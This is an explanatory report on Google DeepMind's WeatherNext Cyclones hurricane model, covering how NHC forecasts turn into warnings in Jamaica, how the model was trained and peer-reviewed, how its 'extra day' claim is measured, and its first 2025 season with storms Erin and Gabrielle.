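# How hurricane forecasters and disaster planners have used Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones

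## How a hurricane forecast becomes a warning

WeatherNext Cyclones is an AI model from Google that predicts the path, strength and size of tropical cyclones, the rotating storms called hurricanes in the Atlantic once their winds reach 74 mph (119 km/h). Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami, which also provides forecasts to nearly 30 countries, began using the model in the 2025 season. It was one of the tools they consulted that October as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica. The storm came ashore there on October 28 at Category 5, the highest category.

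Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the announcement of a paper in the journal *Nature*, advertises the model's benefit as both "an extra day's worth of predictive accuracy" and "an extra day of warning". These are different quantities, and how much of the extra accuracy became extra warning depends on the people who handle a forecast and the deadlines they work to before a warning reaches the coast.

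### The six-hour cycle

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a new official forecast for each active storm every six hours. Each cycle starts at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 or 18:00 UTC (four hours ahead of Miami in summer), and the forecast goes out three hours later. According to the NHC's *Forecast Process*, a page archived in 2008, forecasters receive the position of the storm's centre 45 minutes into the cycle and start the hurricane models at one hour. The first results arrive 20 minutes later, which leaves about 40 minutes to study them and prepare a forecast before the two-hour mark, when forecasters must be conferring with other Weather Service offices and the Department of Defense. Fifteen minutes after the forecast is published, they join a call with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the affected states.

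An NHC forecast gives the storm's position and highest one-minute sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, according to the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). NHC issues the forecast as a set of texts for different readers. The public advisory opens with a table of position, wind, movement and central pressure, followed by a list of coastal watches and warnings and a plain description of the storm and its expected track, according to a copy of NHC's user guide on the Hurricane Watch Net site. A separate forecast advisory adds how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend from the centre, so that a harbour master or an emergency manager can work out when bad weather will arrive, well ahead of the eye. In the forecast discussion, the forecasters set out their reasoning, as described in Penn State's *Operational Forecasting Products from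 the National Hurricane Center*.

Once a watch or warning is in force, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) adds intermediate advisories between the main ones. NHC's *Hurricane Melissa Intermediate Advisory Number 26A* (2025), from 8 p.m. Miami time on 27 October, follows the typical form, giving the storm's position (155 miles southwest of Kingston), winds (175 mph) and movement (northwest at 2 mph). Forecasters can also issue a special advisory at any hour if the storm changes unexpectedly.

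### What the forecasters weigh

Forecasters use several kinds of computer model, and call the output "guidance". Dynamical models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on a grid and can take hours to run on a supercomputer. Statistical models base their predictions on how past storms behaved. AI models such as Google's learn patterns from decades of weather records and, once trained, run very quickly.

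A single run of any model can mislead, because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly. Weather centres therefore run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts of the same storm from one model, and judge the uncertainty by how much the forecasts differ. The ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has 50 members, and so did Google's in 2025.

A consensus is an average across different models. If one model puts the storm 40 miles too far west and another puts it 30 miles too far east, the average is only 5 miles too far west. The June 2026 version of the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists the inputs to each consensus. The main Atlantic track consensus, TVCA, is a plain average of up to six inputs, now including the Google model. Another consensus, HCCA, weights its inputs by past performance and corrects for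 their known biases.

Averaging forecasts helps most when their errors differ, and this is part of what NHC wants from AI. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that physics models and AI models use different methods and so make different errors, which gives forecasters a better view of the range of possible outcomes. He describes the AI models as additions to a toolbox and says they will not replace the forecaster.

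Human forecasters make the final judgement. According to the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) virtual tour, specialists may analyse as many as 12 models and rely on experience when these disagree. They also try to avoid abrupt changes in the forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts for four and five days ahead over 2023–25 and found that the official Atlantic track forecast changed less from one cycle to the next than the leading global models or HCCA did. A forecast that jumps from one side of an island to the other every six hours is of little use to someone deciding whether to evacuate a hospital, even if its average error is acceptable. NHC's official forecasts also have smaller errors, on average, than any individual model, although in the Atlantic in 2025 the Google model's track forecasts were slightly more accurate up to three days ahead.

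### Early guidance: a timed example

A forecaster can use only information that arrives before the deadline. For the cycle that begins at 12:00 UTC, the official forecast is due at 15:00. The Weather Service's global model, the GFS, starts a run from the 12:00 observations but finishes at about 16:00, an hour after the forecast has gone out, so NHC calls it a "late" model.

Forecasters get round this by reusing the previous run, from 06:00. Its six-hour prediction is for 12:00, and they now know where the storm was at that time. Software smooths the old forecast and then shifts it so that its 12:00 position and wind speed match the observed ones. If the 06:00 run had placed the centre 20 miles too far west, the software would move the track 20 miles east. The result counts as "early" guidance for the 12:00 cycle (NHC also calls it an interpolated model). A run can be reused for up to 12 hours,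 so one from midnight can serve the 06:00 and 12:00 cycles but not the 18:00 cycle.

The newest run of a dynamical model, which may be online by late afternoon, is usually not used in that cycle's forecast. NHC's verification tables compare only early versions of models, meaning those available before the forecast deadline. GDMI is the early version of the Google model's ensemble average, so the comparison is a fair test of the guidance forecasters had.

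### Measuring a forecast

After the season, NHC reconstructs each storm's history, called the "best track", and scores every forecast against it. Track error is the distance over the earth's surface between the storm's forecast position and its actual one. NHC gives it in nautical miles, each equal to 1.15 miles or 1.85 km. For the Atlantic in 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues report an average official error of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours, 53 at 48 hours and 162 (about 300 km) at five days. Jamaica is about 235 km long, so with an average five-day error, a storm forecast to hit the island directly could miss it.

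Intensity error is the difference between forecast and actual wind speed, whether the forecast was too high or too low. It is measured in knots (nautical miles per hour). At 48 hours it averaged 13.7 knots in 2025, or about 16 mph, which is about the width of Category 2 on the Saffir–Simpson scale. The scale sorts hurricanes by sustained wind. Category 1 begins at 74 mph, Category 2 at 96, Category 3 at 111, Category 4 at 130 and Category 5 at 157. Forecasters call a hurricane of Category 3 or higher a major hurricane.

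Raw errors depend partly on how awkward a season's storms were, so NHC also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is a formula that uses only the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms. In 2025, the official track forecast had a skill of 72% at 48 hours, which means its errors were 72% smaller than the baseline's.

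The hardest cases involve rapid intensification, a rise in sustained wind of at least 30 knots (35 mph) within 24 hours. A Category 1 hurricane with 90 mph winds can become a Category 3 with 125 mph winds within a day, leaving people prepared for a weaker storm than the one that arrives. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about a tenth of the NHC's forecasts there.

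Until recently, no one type of model was best at predicting both track and intensity. Large-scale air currents steer a hurricane, so predicting its path requires a model of the whole globe, and limited computing power means such a model must use a fairly coarse grid (about 9 km between points for ECMWF's model and 13 km for the GFS). A storm's strength depends on processes around its core that are too small for these grids to capture well, so regional hurricane models cover a smaller area and use a fine grid around the storm, with points 2 km apart or less. Atlantic forecast scores from 2023–25 fit this explanation. ECMWF's global model was the best individual model for track but had little or no skill for intensity, for which two regional models led at most lead times. The Google model predicts both on a 28 km grid, coarser than any of these, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is still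 an open question why this works.

### Watches, warnings and who issues them

A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible in an area, and a hurricane warning means that forecasters expect them. NHC issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects the first tropical-storm-force winds (39 mph, or 63 km/h) and a warning about 36 hours before, because people should finish their preparations before those winds arrive.

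Jamaica uses the same lead times with slightly different wording. The Meteorological Service of Jamaica's *Bulletin No 17* (2025) defines a hurricane watch as a possible threat of hurricane conditions, with sustained winds of 119 km/h or more, within 48 hours. A later release from the service defines a hurricane warning as dangerous hurricane effects expected within 36 hours. Read literally, the watch's 48 hours are measured to the arrival of hurricane-force winds, and weaker but still damaging winds will arrive some hours sooner.

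These lead times are conventions, and agencies can change them. NHC's archived page from 2008 gives 36 hours for a watch and 24 for a warning; the centre has since increased these to 48 and 36 hours. It took this rule change to give people the extra warning time.

NHC analyses the storm and issues the forecast, but Jamaica's Meteorological Service decides when to put the island under a watch or warning. NHC also houses the regional hurricane centre of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency. The *WMO Register of Alerting Authorities* lists the Service as Jamaica's alerting authority. When the Service issues a warning, NHC includes it in the summary of its advisories.

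The third body, the Office of Disaster Preparedness and Emergency Management (ODPEM), turns the warning into instructions. *The National Disaster Response Coordination Plan Jamaica* (Carby, 2021) sets out the procedure. The Meteorological Service alerts ODPEM and supplies the technical content of the message. ODPEM adds safety advice and sends the message out through the media and its own channels. ODPEM's director general also declares the threat level, on a scale of green, yellow, orange and red. At red, which means that impact is imminent, ODPEM opens the National Emergency Operations Centre. ODPEM also leads evacuations, after agreeing with the scientific agencies which areas to evacuate and when. A large planned evacuation needs approval from the executive of a national council that the prime minister chairs. The labour and social security ministry has the main responsibility for shelters.

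### Days ahead: what planners have to do

Evacuation takes the longest. Craig Fugate, a former head of FEMA, said in an interview on Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) that some small towns can evacuate in less than 12 hours, while the Florida Keys could take two days. The Conversation's *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls* gives worst-case estimates for a major hurricane with many tourists and a slow public response: 29 hours for the area around Myrtle Beach in South Carolina and 35 for Charleston. Evacuations have to finish before tropical-storm-force winds arrive, so a 36-hour warning would leave Charleston one hour to spare, and the Keys would have to start evacuating when the watch is issued or earlier.

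People on those coasts can drive inland. In Jamaica, evacuation mostly means moving people from riverbanks, hillsides and low shores to shelters on the same island. The journeys are shorter, but the shelters need staff and supplies. ODPEM (2025) put 881 shelters and more than 1,700 trained managers on standby when the hurricane watch for Melissa took effect, which by definition was about two days before the storm was expected. Food, water and tarpaulins have to reach the parishes while the roads are still passable, and the time this takes depends on the roads and on what is already in store. Supplies from abroad must arrive before the ports and airports close.

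Small boats come in early. In its bulletin of 23 October, issued under the same watch, the Meteorological Service told fishers that they should already be in port. Closing a commercial harbour takes longer because ships must finish loading or put to sea, and the time varies with the traffic. Airports have a clearer trigger. Before Melissa, the transport minister, Daryl Vaz, said that Jamaica's two international airports could close within 24 hours of a hurricane warning, and only once the Meteorological Service had issued one (McLeod, *Jamaica's airports may close within 24 hours of Hurricane Warning*).

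### An extra day of accuracy and an extra day of warning

An extra day of accuracy means that a model's three-day forecasts are, on average, about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. This does not necessarily increase warning time, which is the interval between an official message and the arrival of dangerous conditions.

Suppose tropical-storm-force winds will reach a coast at noon on Friday. With a model that is a day better, forecasters can predict the storm's position as accurately at noon on Tuesday as they could at noon on Wednesday with older models. Under the 48-hour convention, they still issue the watch at noon on Wednesday and the warning twelve hours later, so an airport that waits for the warning closes no sooner than before. The better model helps by making the watch more likely to cover the right stretch of coast, but people who wait for the watch get no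 extra time to prepare.

A better forecast helps those who are prepared to act on it before the formal warning. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat*, a study of when local authorities issue evacuation warnings, found that nearly 30% of jurisdictions did so before NHC's hurricane warning, while 5% waited more than 25 hours after it. The same improvement in a forecast could therefore give one place an extra day to prepare but make no difference in another.

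Google measured its extra day against other individual models, but the public receives NHC's official forecast, which already draws on many models and is usually better than any of them. Adding one very good model should therefore improve the official forecast by less than that model's lead over its rivals. Some of the benefit may also be better preparation rather than more time. If forecasters can say three days out that a storm will probably arrive as a Category 5 and not a Category 2, planners may clear more of the coast and choose stronger buildings for shelters, even if they start no earlier.

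## The model and its tests before the 2025 season

Hurricane Otis struck Acapulco, on Mexico's Pacific coast, in October 2023 as a Category 5 storm. Many models had predicted that it would stay fairly weak, a Google DeepMind researcher said in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind just changed hurricane forecasting forever with new AI model*. The team showed NHC forecasters its own cyclone model's predictions for Otis. According to the researcher, the forecasters replied that the model would probably have given them an earlier signal of the danger. This is weak evidence, because the developers chose the storm afterwards and the forecasters' opinion is second-hand. But Otis was a demanding example, because AI weather models in 2023 were worst at predicting strength.

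In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024), DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues tested four open-source AI models on northern-hemisphere storms from May to November 2023. They scored more than 1,200 forecasts by the National Hurricane Center's rules. The track forecasts were good. GraphCast, an earlier Google model, had track errors 15% smaller than the best conventional model's at four days and 28% smaller at five. The wind speed forecasts were very poor. Their average error rose to about 40 knots (46 mph) after three days, and nearly all of them were too low. Even after software had adjusted each forecast to the storm's current strength, the errors were larger than a simple baseline's, which means the forecasts had no skill.

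DeMaria and colleagues suggest two reasons why the AI models forecast hurricane winds that were too weak. All four models had learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates the peak winds of hurricanes. The developers had also trained them to minimise the average error across the whole map, which favours blurred storms. If a model puts a hurricane 15 km from its true position, the scoring penalises it once for forecasting strong winds where there were none and again for missing them where they occurred. A weaker, broader storm reduces both penalties. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers took an idealised storm with 53-knot winds, shifted it 15 km every six hours, and each time picked the strength and width that best fitted the original. Over seven simulated days, the storm spread out and weakened to about the same wind speed as the AI forecasts, though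 more slowly at first.

### Weather Lab opens

Google's team took its forecasts to Miami before it published them. Olivia Graham, a product manager, went through a map of current storms with an NHC forecaster, which showed predictions from the new model alongside the official models. The forecaster found it helpful but told Graham that much of the centre's work concerns what might happen before a cyclone forms, according to Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*. Selected testers had access about two months before the public did.

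The Weather Lab site opened on 12 June 2025 with 50 scenarios for each storm, running up to 15 days ahead, and more than two years of past predictions for outside researchers to check. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) described the site as a research tool and referred users to their own weather agencies for official warnings. The company also published its first test results. Kate Musgrave's group at the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA), at Colorado State University, had found the model's skill comparable to or greater than that of the best operational models. Musgrave looked forward to confirming this with real-time forecasts in the 2025 season.

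Musgrave, DeMaria, Franklin and four NHC staff later became co-authors of the *Nature* paper on the model. Two of those staff, Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote the centre's verification report. So the tests had help from people who evaluate hurricane forecasts professionally, but the tests were not independent of the project.

### From two weather maps to fifty scenarios

A forecast starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, taken six hours apart. They come from ECMWF, whose software estimates the state of the atmosphere by combining observations with an earlier forecast. Each snapshot is a grid of roughly a million points, spaced every 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude, or about 28 km at the equator. Each point has values for wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities at 13 pressure levels, as well as conditions at the surface.

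A neural network takes the two snapshots and calculates the weather six hours later. The software then drops the older snapshot, adds the new one and runs the network again. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the paper that introduced the method, write the probability of a whole sequence of weather states X as a product of single steps:

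p(X¹, …, Xᵀ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = p(X¹ | X⁰, X⁻¹) × p(X² | X¹, X⁰) × … × p(Xᵀ | Xᵀ⁻¹, Xᵀ⁻²)

With nothing else added, the network would give the same forecast every time. To produce different scenarios, the software draws 32 random numbers for each scenario at each step and feeds them into layers throughout the network. In effect they nudge its parameters, the roughly 180 million numbers that training has set:

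θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ* is the central set of parameters, ε is the random vector, and Δ is a matrix, also learned in training, that determines how the random numbers shift the parameters. The same 32 numbers act on the whole globe, so the weather in one region of a scenario tends to fit the weather in neighboring regions. Alet and colleagues speculate that this is why the scenarios are coherent even though each grid point is scored separately in training.

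The random numbers represent chance in the weather. Forecasts can also be wrong because the network learned inaccurate patterns from its data, so the developers train four copies from different random starting points and use them all. Each copy produces 16 scenarios, and the software keeps 50 of the 64, drawn almost equally from the four copies. Unlike conventional ensembles, this one does not vary the starting snapshots, so it treats ECMWF's estimate of the present weather as exact.

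One 15-day scenario takes just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and 64 chips can produce the whole set in parallel. The model is eight times as fast as GenCast, Google's previous AI ensemble, which refines each step through about 40 passes of its network. Despite this speed, the forecast misses NHC's deadline because the model cannot start until ECMWF's snapshots arrive. Forecasters therefore use an adjusted earlier run, as they do with conventional models.

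Training also had to avoid the blurring that DeMaria and colleagues had found. The network produces two scenarios, x₁ and x₂, for each training case, and the software compares them with what happened, y, using a measure called the continuous ranked probability score:

score = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

The score is the average error of two scenarios minus half the gap between them, and lower is better. If the true wind speed was 100 knots, scenarios of 90 and 120 knots score (10 + 20)/2 − 15 = 0, because the truth lies between them. Scenarios of 70 and 80 knots score (30 + 20)/2 − 5 = 20, which is the error of the closer one. Very widely spread scenarios score badly over many cases, because both will often be far off on the same side. The network therefore scores best when its scenarios vary about as much as real storms do, and merging them into one weak, blurred storm doesn't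 improve its score.

### Learning storms as well as weather

A network trained on the weather data alone would still underestimate the strength of hurricanes. The developers therefore added IBTrACS, an international archive of tropical cyclones, which gave them the recorded position, wind, pressure and size of nearly 5,000 storms.

A neural network that works on maps cannot use a table of storms directly, so Google DeepMind converted the table into maps. One map has a smooth bump centred on each recorded storm, and the bump's height gives the probability that a cyclone is there. Other maps give the storm's top wind speed, central pressure and wind extent in each quadrant, but only near its centre. The network learns to predict these maps along with the weather. A tracking program then follows the bump between time steps and reads the storm's strength and size from the other maps.

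WeatherNext Cyclones can forecast Category 5 winds on a 28 km grid because it infers from the surrounding weather what wind speed a forecaster would have recorded. Earlier AI models took the strongest wind on their own coarse map, which was always too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones does not simulate the inside of the storm, and its storm maps have no effect on the weather it calculates next. An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that the first manuscript blurred the distinction between inferring and simulating, and called its talk of a "paradigm shift" overstated. In the *Peer Review File*, published with the paper, the researchers accept the point about simulation and say they now write "infer" where they had written "resolve".

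The same referee asked why the network had to learn weather and storms together, when a second model could estimate the storms from a finished weather forecast. Alet, Andersson and colleagues replied that 5,000 storms are too few to learn from alone, and that what the network learns from the weather also helps it predict storms. Their experiments give this only modest support. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, they compared networks trained with and without storm records, using the same conventional tracking program for both. Joint training slightly improved track forecasts from about five to seven days ahead and made almost no difference to intensity forecasts. The clear gain in intensity came from reading the wind speed off the storm maps that the network had learned to predict. Neither experiment tested the separately trained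 storm model that the referee had suggested.

### Which version ran when

The model that opened on Weather Lab on 12 June 2025 had a simpler tracking program than the one in the *Nature* paper. That program averaged values around the storm's centre, which smoothed them, and its tracks sometimes jumped. The team replaced it on 25 September without changing the neural network. According to Alet and colleagues, the change made intensity forecasts noticeably better and storm-size forecasts much better. The paper's results for 2023 and 2024 come from the later program, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy of the version that NHC used for the first three and a half months.

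Google also has a model called WeatherNext 2. Google DeepMind describes it as "a later update that we operationalized in October", meaning October 2025, but doesn't give the day. It lists WeatherNext 2 separately from WeatherNext Cyclones, which ran during the hurricane season. Alet and colleagues report in their supplement that WeatherNext Cyclones, with the new tracking program, ran in real time for the rest of 2025. By that account, this version rather than WeatherNext 2 produced the cyclone forecasts for Hurricane Melissa in late October.

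### The tests on 2023 and 2024 storms

To forecast the 2023 season, the developers trained the model on data up to the end of 2022. For 2024, they retrained it with 2023 data added. Neither version was trained on the storms it forecast, and the team had fixed the design beforehand.

The paper compares the model with three main alternatives. ECMWF's ensemble (ENS) was the standard for track. The Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS), a US regional model with a 2 km grid that moves with the storm, was the standard for intensity and runs only in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. The third, GenCast, is an AI model. Its forecast winds were too weak, so the team corrected them with a formula that links a storm's central pressure to its wind speed, which made the comparison tougher. The basic measure for each ensemble was the error in its scenarios' average position and average wind speed,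 compared with the storm's true values.

WeatherNext Cyclones had smaller track errors than every physics-based model in the comparison at all lead times up to five days, and smaller intensity errors at almost all of them. In Google DeepMind's charts, its three-day forecasts had average errors of around 100 km in track and 11 knots in intensity. When Weather Lab opened, Google DeepMind had announced that the model's five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of ENS.

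When Alet and colleagues mapped the differences storm by storm, they found that their model beat HAFS on intensity less consistently than it beat ENS on track. They told a referee, in the *Peer Review File*, that the model's intensity errors grow with storm strength (a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5). An average over all storms therefore understates the error to expect in a major hurricane. However, they found no sign that the model's advantage over HAFS depends on storm strength.

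For a storm like Otis, the more relevant test is how well the model predicts rapid intensification. The share of the 50 scenarios that include it gives a probability, and the forecaster decides how high that must be before raising the alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but gives more false alarms. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the model often gave fewer false alarms than the leading operational models when it caught the same share of cases. But the team followed NHC's practice and tested this only for the first 24 hours of each forecast, so the result cannot show that forecasters would have had an extra day's notice of Otis.

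### Reading an extra day off two curves

The "extra day" comes from a graph with lead time along the bottom and average error up the side. Each model has a curve, which rises because forecasts get worse with time. To compare two models, choose an error, draw a horizontal line at that height and note where it meets each curve. The distance between the two points is the gain in lead time:

gain at error e = (lead time at which the new model reaches e) − (lead time at which the old model reaches e)

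If the old model's average error is 100 km at two days and the new model's is 100 km at three, the gain is 24 hours, which is the extra day Google advertised. Google could also have used the same error curves to report how many kilometres smaller the new model's error is at three days.

Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext Cyclones with ENS on storms worldwide from 2023 and 2024. Its track error reached 300 km 27 hours later in the forecast than that of ENS. For intensity, they compared it with HWRF, an older US hurricane model that HAFS has since replaced, and its error reached 15 knots 40 hours later. In the method paper, they had compared an earlier version, trained on weather alone, with GenCast on 2023 storms and found a track advantage of about 24 hours for forecasts three to five and a half days ahead. Part of that advantage came from the earlier version's six-hour steps, which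 suit the tracking software better than GenCast's twelve-hour steps.

| Forecast | Compared with | Where the gain was measured | Gain in lead time | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | ENS (average of scenarios) | Five-day forecasts, Atlantic and eastern Pacific, 2023–24 | 36 hours | 140 km |
| Track | ENS (average of scenarios) | At 300 km error, worldwide, 2023–24 | 27 hours | 100 km |
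| Track | GenCast (average of scenarios) | 3 to 5.5 days ahead, 2023, weather-only version | About 24 hours | Not stated |
| Intensity | HWRF (single run) | At 15 knots error, Atlantic and eastern Pacific, 2023–24 | 40 hours | 4 knots |

"An extra day" is a reasonable summary of the track gain, though the exact number depends on the rival model, the region and the error level at which the forecasts are compared. Average intensity errors grow slowly with lead time, so a small difference in error can equal many hours of lead time. The 40-hour gain in intensity sounds bigger than the 27-hour gain in track, but it corresponds to only 4 knots (less than 5 mph), about a third of the width of Category 2, and a planner would notice a 100 km difference in a storm's position much sooner.

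Google's other comparison, that the gain equals a decade of progress, comes from the same kind of graph. ENS track forecasts took about 22 hours longer to reach an error of 300 km in 2015–24 than in 2005–14. HWRF intensity forecasts took about 31 hours longer to reach an error of 15 knots in 2019–24 than in 2009–14. The AI model's gains are larger than both, but they build on much of the physics-based models' earlier progress, because the model was trained on ECMWF's reconstructions of past weather and starts every forecast from ECMWF's snapshots. Alet and colleagues acknowledge this for track forecasts.

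### What the comparison rewards

A forecast enters these averages only if every model in the comparison predicts that the storm still exists at that time. This is NHC's own rule, and it stops a model from scoring better by having no forecasts for the hard cases, but it also leaves misses out of the averages. A referee complained in the *Peer Review File* that the rule strongly favours cautious models, with "many misses but excellent forecasts for the few systems they predict", and asked for each model's hit rate. The authors declined, saying that regional models do not run for every storm, so a hit rate would count a run that never took place as a miss.

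They pointed instead to a test that includes every storm and every false alarm. It takes the position of someone who must choose whether to pay for protection. If moving equipment out of a port costs $10,000 and leaving it there in a hurricane would cost $1 million, it makes sense to move it whenever the chance of a hurricane is above 1%. The test adds up such a person's expenses over many forecasts and compares them with what they would have spent knowing only how often storms occur there:

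value = (expense without forecast − expense with forecast) / (expense without forecast − expense with perfect forecast)

On this measure, WeatherNext Cyclones did better than ENS at many lead times, up to ten days ahead. The calculation assumes, for every model, that users act at whichever probability would have served them best, which few could know in advance. Even so, this test comes closest to a disaster planner's problem. Its result resolves the concern about over-cautious forecasts at least in the comparison with ENS, but the test did not include the regional models.

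The intensity test also compares an average of the AI model's 50 scenarios with single runs of HAFS and HWRF. An ensemble's average usually beats a single run of an equally good model, because errors cancel among the scenarios much as they do in a consensus. A referee called the comparison unfair, and Alet and colleagues concede that ensemble averages have "a systematic advantage". They reply that forecasters use ensemble averages, and that NHC scores them beside single runs in its own reports. That is a good defence for a forecaster who wants the best available number, but a weaker one for a scientist who wants to know whether the AI model models intensity better than HAFS does. The track gain over ENS is unaffected, because ENS is also an average there.

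The paper's tests compared Google's model with the ENS run from six hours earlier. That run usually reaches forecasters too late, so they use the one from twelve hours earlier. Google's model should therefore have a larger advantage over ENS in practice than the published figures show.

The paper does not compare WeatherNext Cyclones directly with NHC's official forecast, but the team did test adding it to NHC's consensus models. This improved the intensity consensus at lead times up to five days, and one referee judged that it greatly improved the skill of both the track and intensity consensus. In a similar test, DeMaria and colleagues found that adding four older AI models to a track consensus cut its five-day error by 11%, which they estimated equals more than five years of progress in NHC's own five-day track forecasts. That gain was much smaller than the best individual lead among those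 AI models, which was 28%.

### What the referees wanted to know

The team submitted the paper to *Nature* under the name CycloneCast. The referees were impressed. One had independently evaluated the live forecasts on Weather Lab and found that they predicted the odds of different intensities and of rapid intensification better than existing models did. That referee also pressed the team hardest about what the paper had left out.

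The first complaint in that review was a "general lack of transparency". The manuscript did not give the network's exact design, its number of parameters or the computing power it needed, and the accompanying code covered only parts of the system. The authors added the missing figures, including about four days of training for each of the four copies, and promised to release the code and the trained parameters on publication. In the second round, the referee ran their demonstration without trouble but noted that the network's design and parameters were still missing. Google released both with the paper in August 2026.

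Data quality was harder to settle. The model learns wind speeds from US agencies' records, even for storms in the Indian Ocean or the western Pacific, because other agencies average the wind over different periods. The records are best in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, where NHC is responsible. The referee asked whether the model might apply patterns learned there to regions where they do not hold. The authors answered that the weather data are equally good everywhere and that their tests show consistent improvement in every region. Those tests, however, are only as reliable as the records used to score them, which are the same records whose quality the referee had questioned.

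The claim of forecasts up to 15 days ahead was also questioned, since the manuscript showed little evidence beyond five days. The authors replied that few cyclones last more than seven days and that HAFS forecasts stop at five and a half. They had tested cyclone probabilities to ten days, where the ENS cyclone tracks end, and general weather to 15. The model therefore runs to 15 days, but its skill with cyclones is untested in the last five.

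The last gap concerns storm formation, which the forecaster in Miami had raised with Graham. The manuscript said that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis", the formation of tropical cyclones, and the referee asked for at least one direct test of when and where it predicts new storms. The authors removed the sentence and did not run the test. They argued that their probability scores already count forecasts of future storms, and that the exact time a cyclone forms is one of the least certain entries in the records. They added that some NHC forecasters had asked them not to feed the centre's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists into future versions, so that the model's predictions would be independent of it.

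## The first season in use at the National Hurricane Center, 2025

Before National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasters used the Google model on live storms, the centre tested it on storms from the 2022 to 2024 seasons. The tests went well, according to Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Florida television station Local 10, in *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). Wallace Hogsett, NHC's science operations officer, told the National Weather Service that the centre tests every AI tool thoroughly before using it for operational decisions. He described 2024 and 2025 as years of learning how the new models behave and building trust in them. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they gradually brought the models into the official forecast.

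NHC received Google's forecasts alongside AI forecasts from ECMWF and from NOAA, the US government agency that includes NHC. A screenshot published with Hogsett's interview shows an experimental version of the centre's display software, with Google's scenarios for Tropical Storm Gabrielle in orange and NOAA's in yellow on the same map, so a forecaster could see where the two ensembles disagreed.

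GDMI, the average of Google's scenarios, was missing for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) calls the Google model "very useful" but adds that forecasts from some AI models did not reliably arrive in time for routine use.

### Erin: a strong start and a missed turn

Erin became a tropical storm on 11 August. The next afternoon, in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Erin Discussion Number 6* (2025), the forecaster placed the official track closest to the Google model and HCCA, the consensus that corrects its inputs for known biases. Five days later, in *Hurricane Erin Discussion Number 27* (2025), another forecaster put the track roughly midway between the two. Lowry calls corrected consensus models the gold standard of hurricane forecasting, so the experimental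 model had gained prominence quickly. But the discussions give no numerical weights, so readers cannot tell from them how far the Google model moved the official track.

James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, circulated the first scores after Erin ended. GDMI had the smallest track and intensity errors of any guidance for the first 72 hours. After that, HAFS, the US regional hurricane model, did better. *Fernand's finale, Erin's warm Europe, an AI modeling W*, an article on the weather site The Eyewall, reports that GDMI also beat the official track forecast from 12 to 72 hours. NHC's later report on Erin seems to have credited more models. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* summarizes that report, listing the Google model, one version of HAFS and HCCA as the best for track, and the Google model, the consensus models and HMON, another US regional model, as the best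 for intensity.

Lowry had a more practical objection. Erin's most important moment for the US coast was its turn north and out to sea, and the Google model, like many others, got the timing wrong. HCCA did much better on the turn although its average error was larger. Lowry suggests that the AI model had kept its straight-line distance error low at the cost of larger errors along the track (the storm is early or late) and across it (the storm is too far left or right). That can't be quite right for any single forecast, because the two parts combine into the distance by Pythagoras's rule:

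distance² ≈ (along-track error)² + (cross-track error)²

A forecast with the smaller distance cannot be worse in both parts. More likely, the Google model was closer than HCCA in most of its forecasts but further off in the ones that mattered for the turn. Averaging may partly explain this. If half of the 50 scenarios turn a storm on Tuesday and half on Wednesday, their average follows a path between the two that few of the scenarios take. A forecaster has to look at all 50 to see this.

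Erin also showed the limits of all the intensity forecasts. On 12 August, NHC predicted winds of 110 mph for the afternoon of the 16th, close to the consensus models' forecasts at that lead time. Erin's winds reached 160 mph that afternoon, after increasing by 75 knots (86 mph) in 24 hours.

A week before Erin formed, Google's scenarios showed that a storm might develop in that area. According to The Eyewall's review, they also showed a second storm, just ahead of Erin, that never developed. Several other models also wrongly forecast that second storm.

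### Gabrielle: the forecasters did better

Tropical Storm Gabrielle formed on 17 September and headed towards Bermuda. In the next night's discussion, the National Hurricane Center (2025) put the official track between the consensus models to the west and the Google model to the east. Twelve hours later, HCCA and the Google model had diverged again, this time with HCCA to the north. *Tropical Storm Gabrielle Discussion Number 10* (National Hurricane Center, 2025) explains that the forecasters shifted the official track slightly north but kept it on the southern side of the consensus. Both HCCA and the Google model influenced the forecast, but the forecasters followed neither completely.

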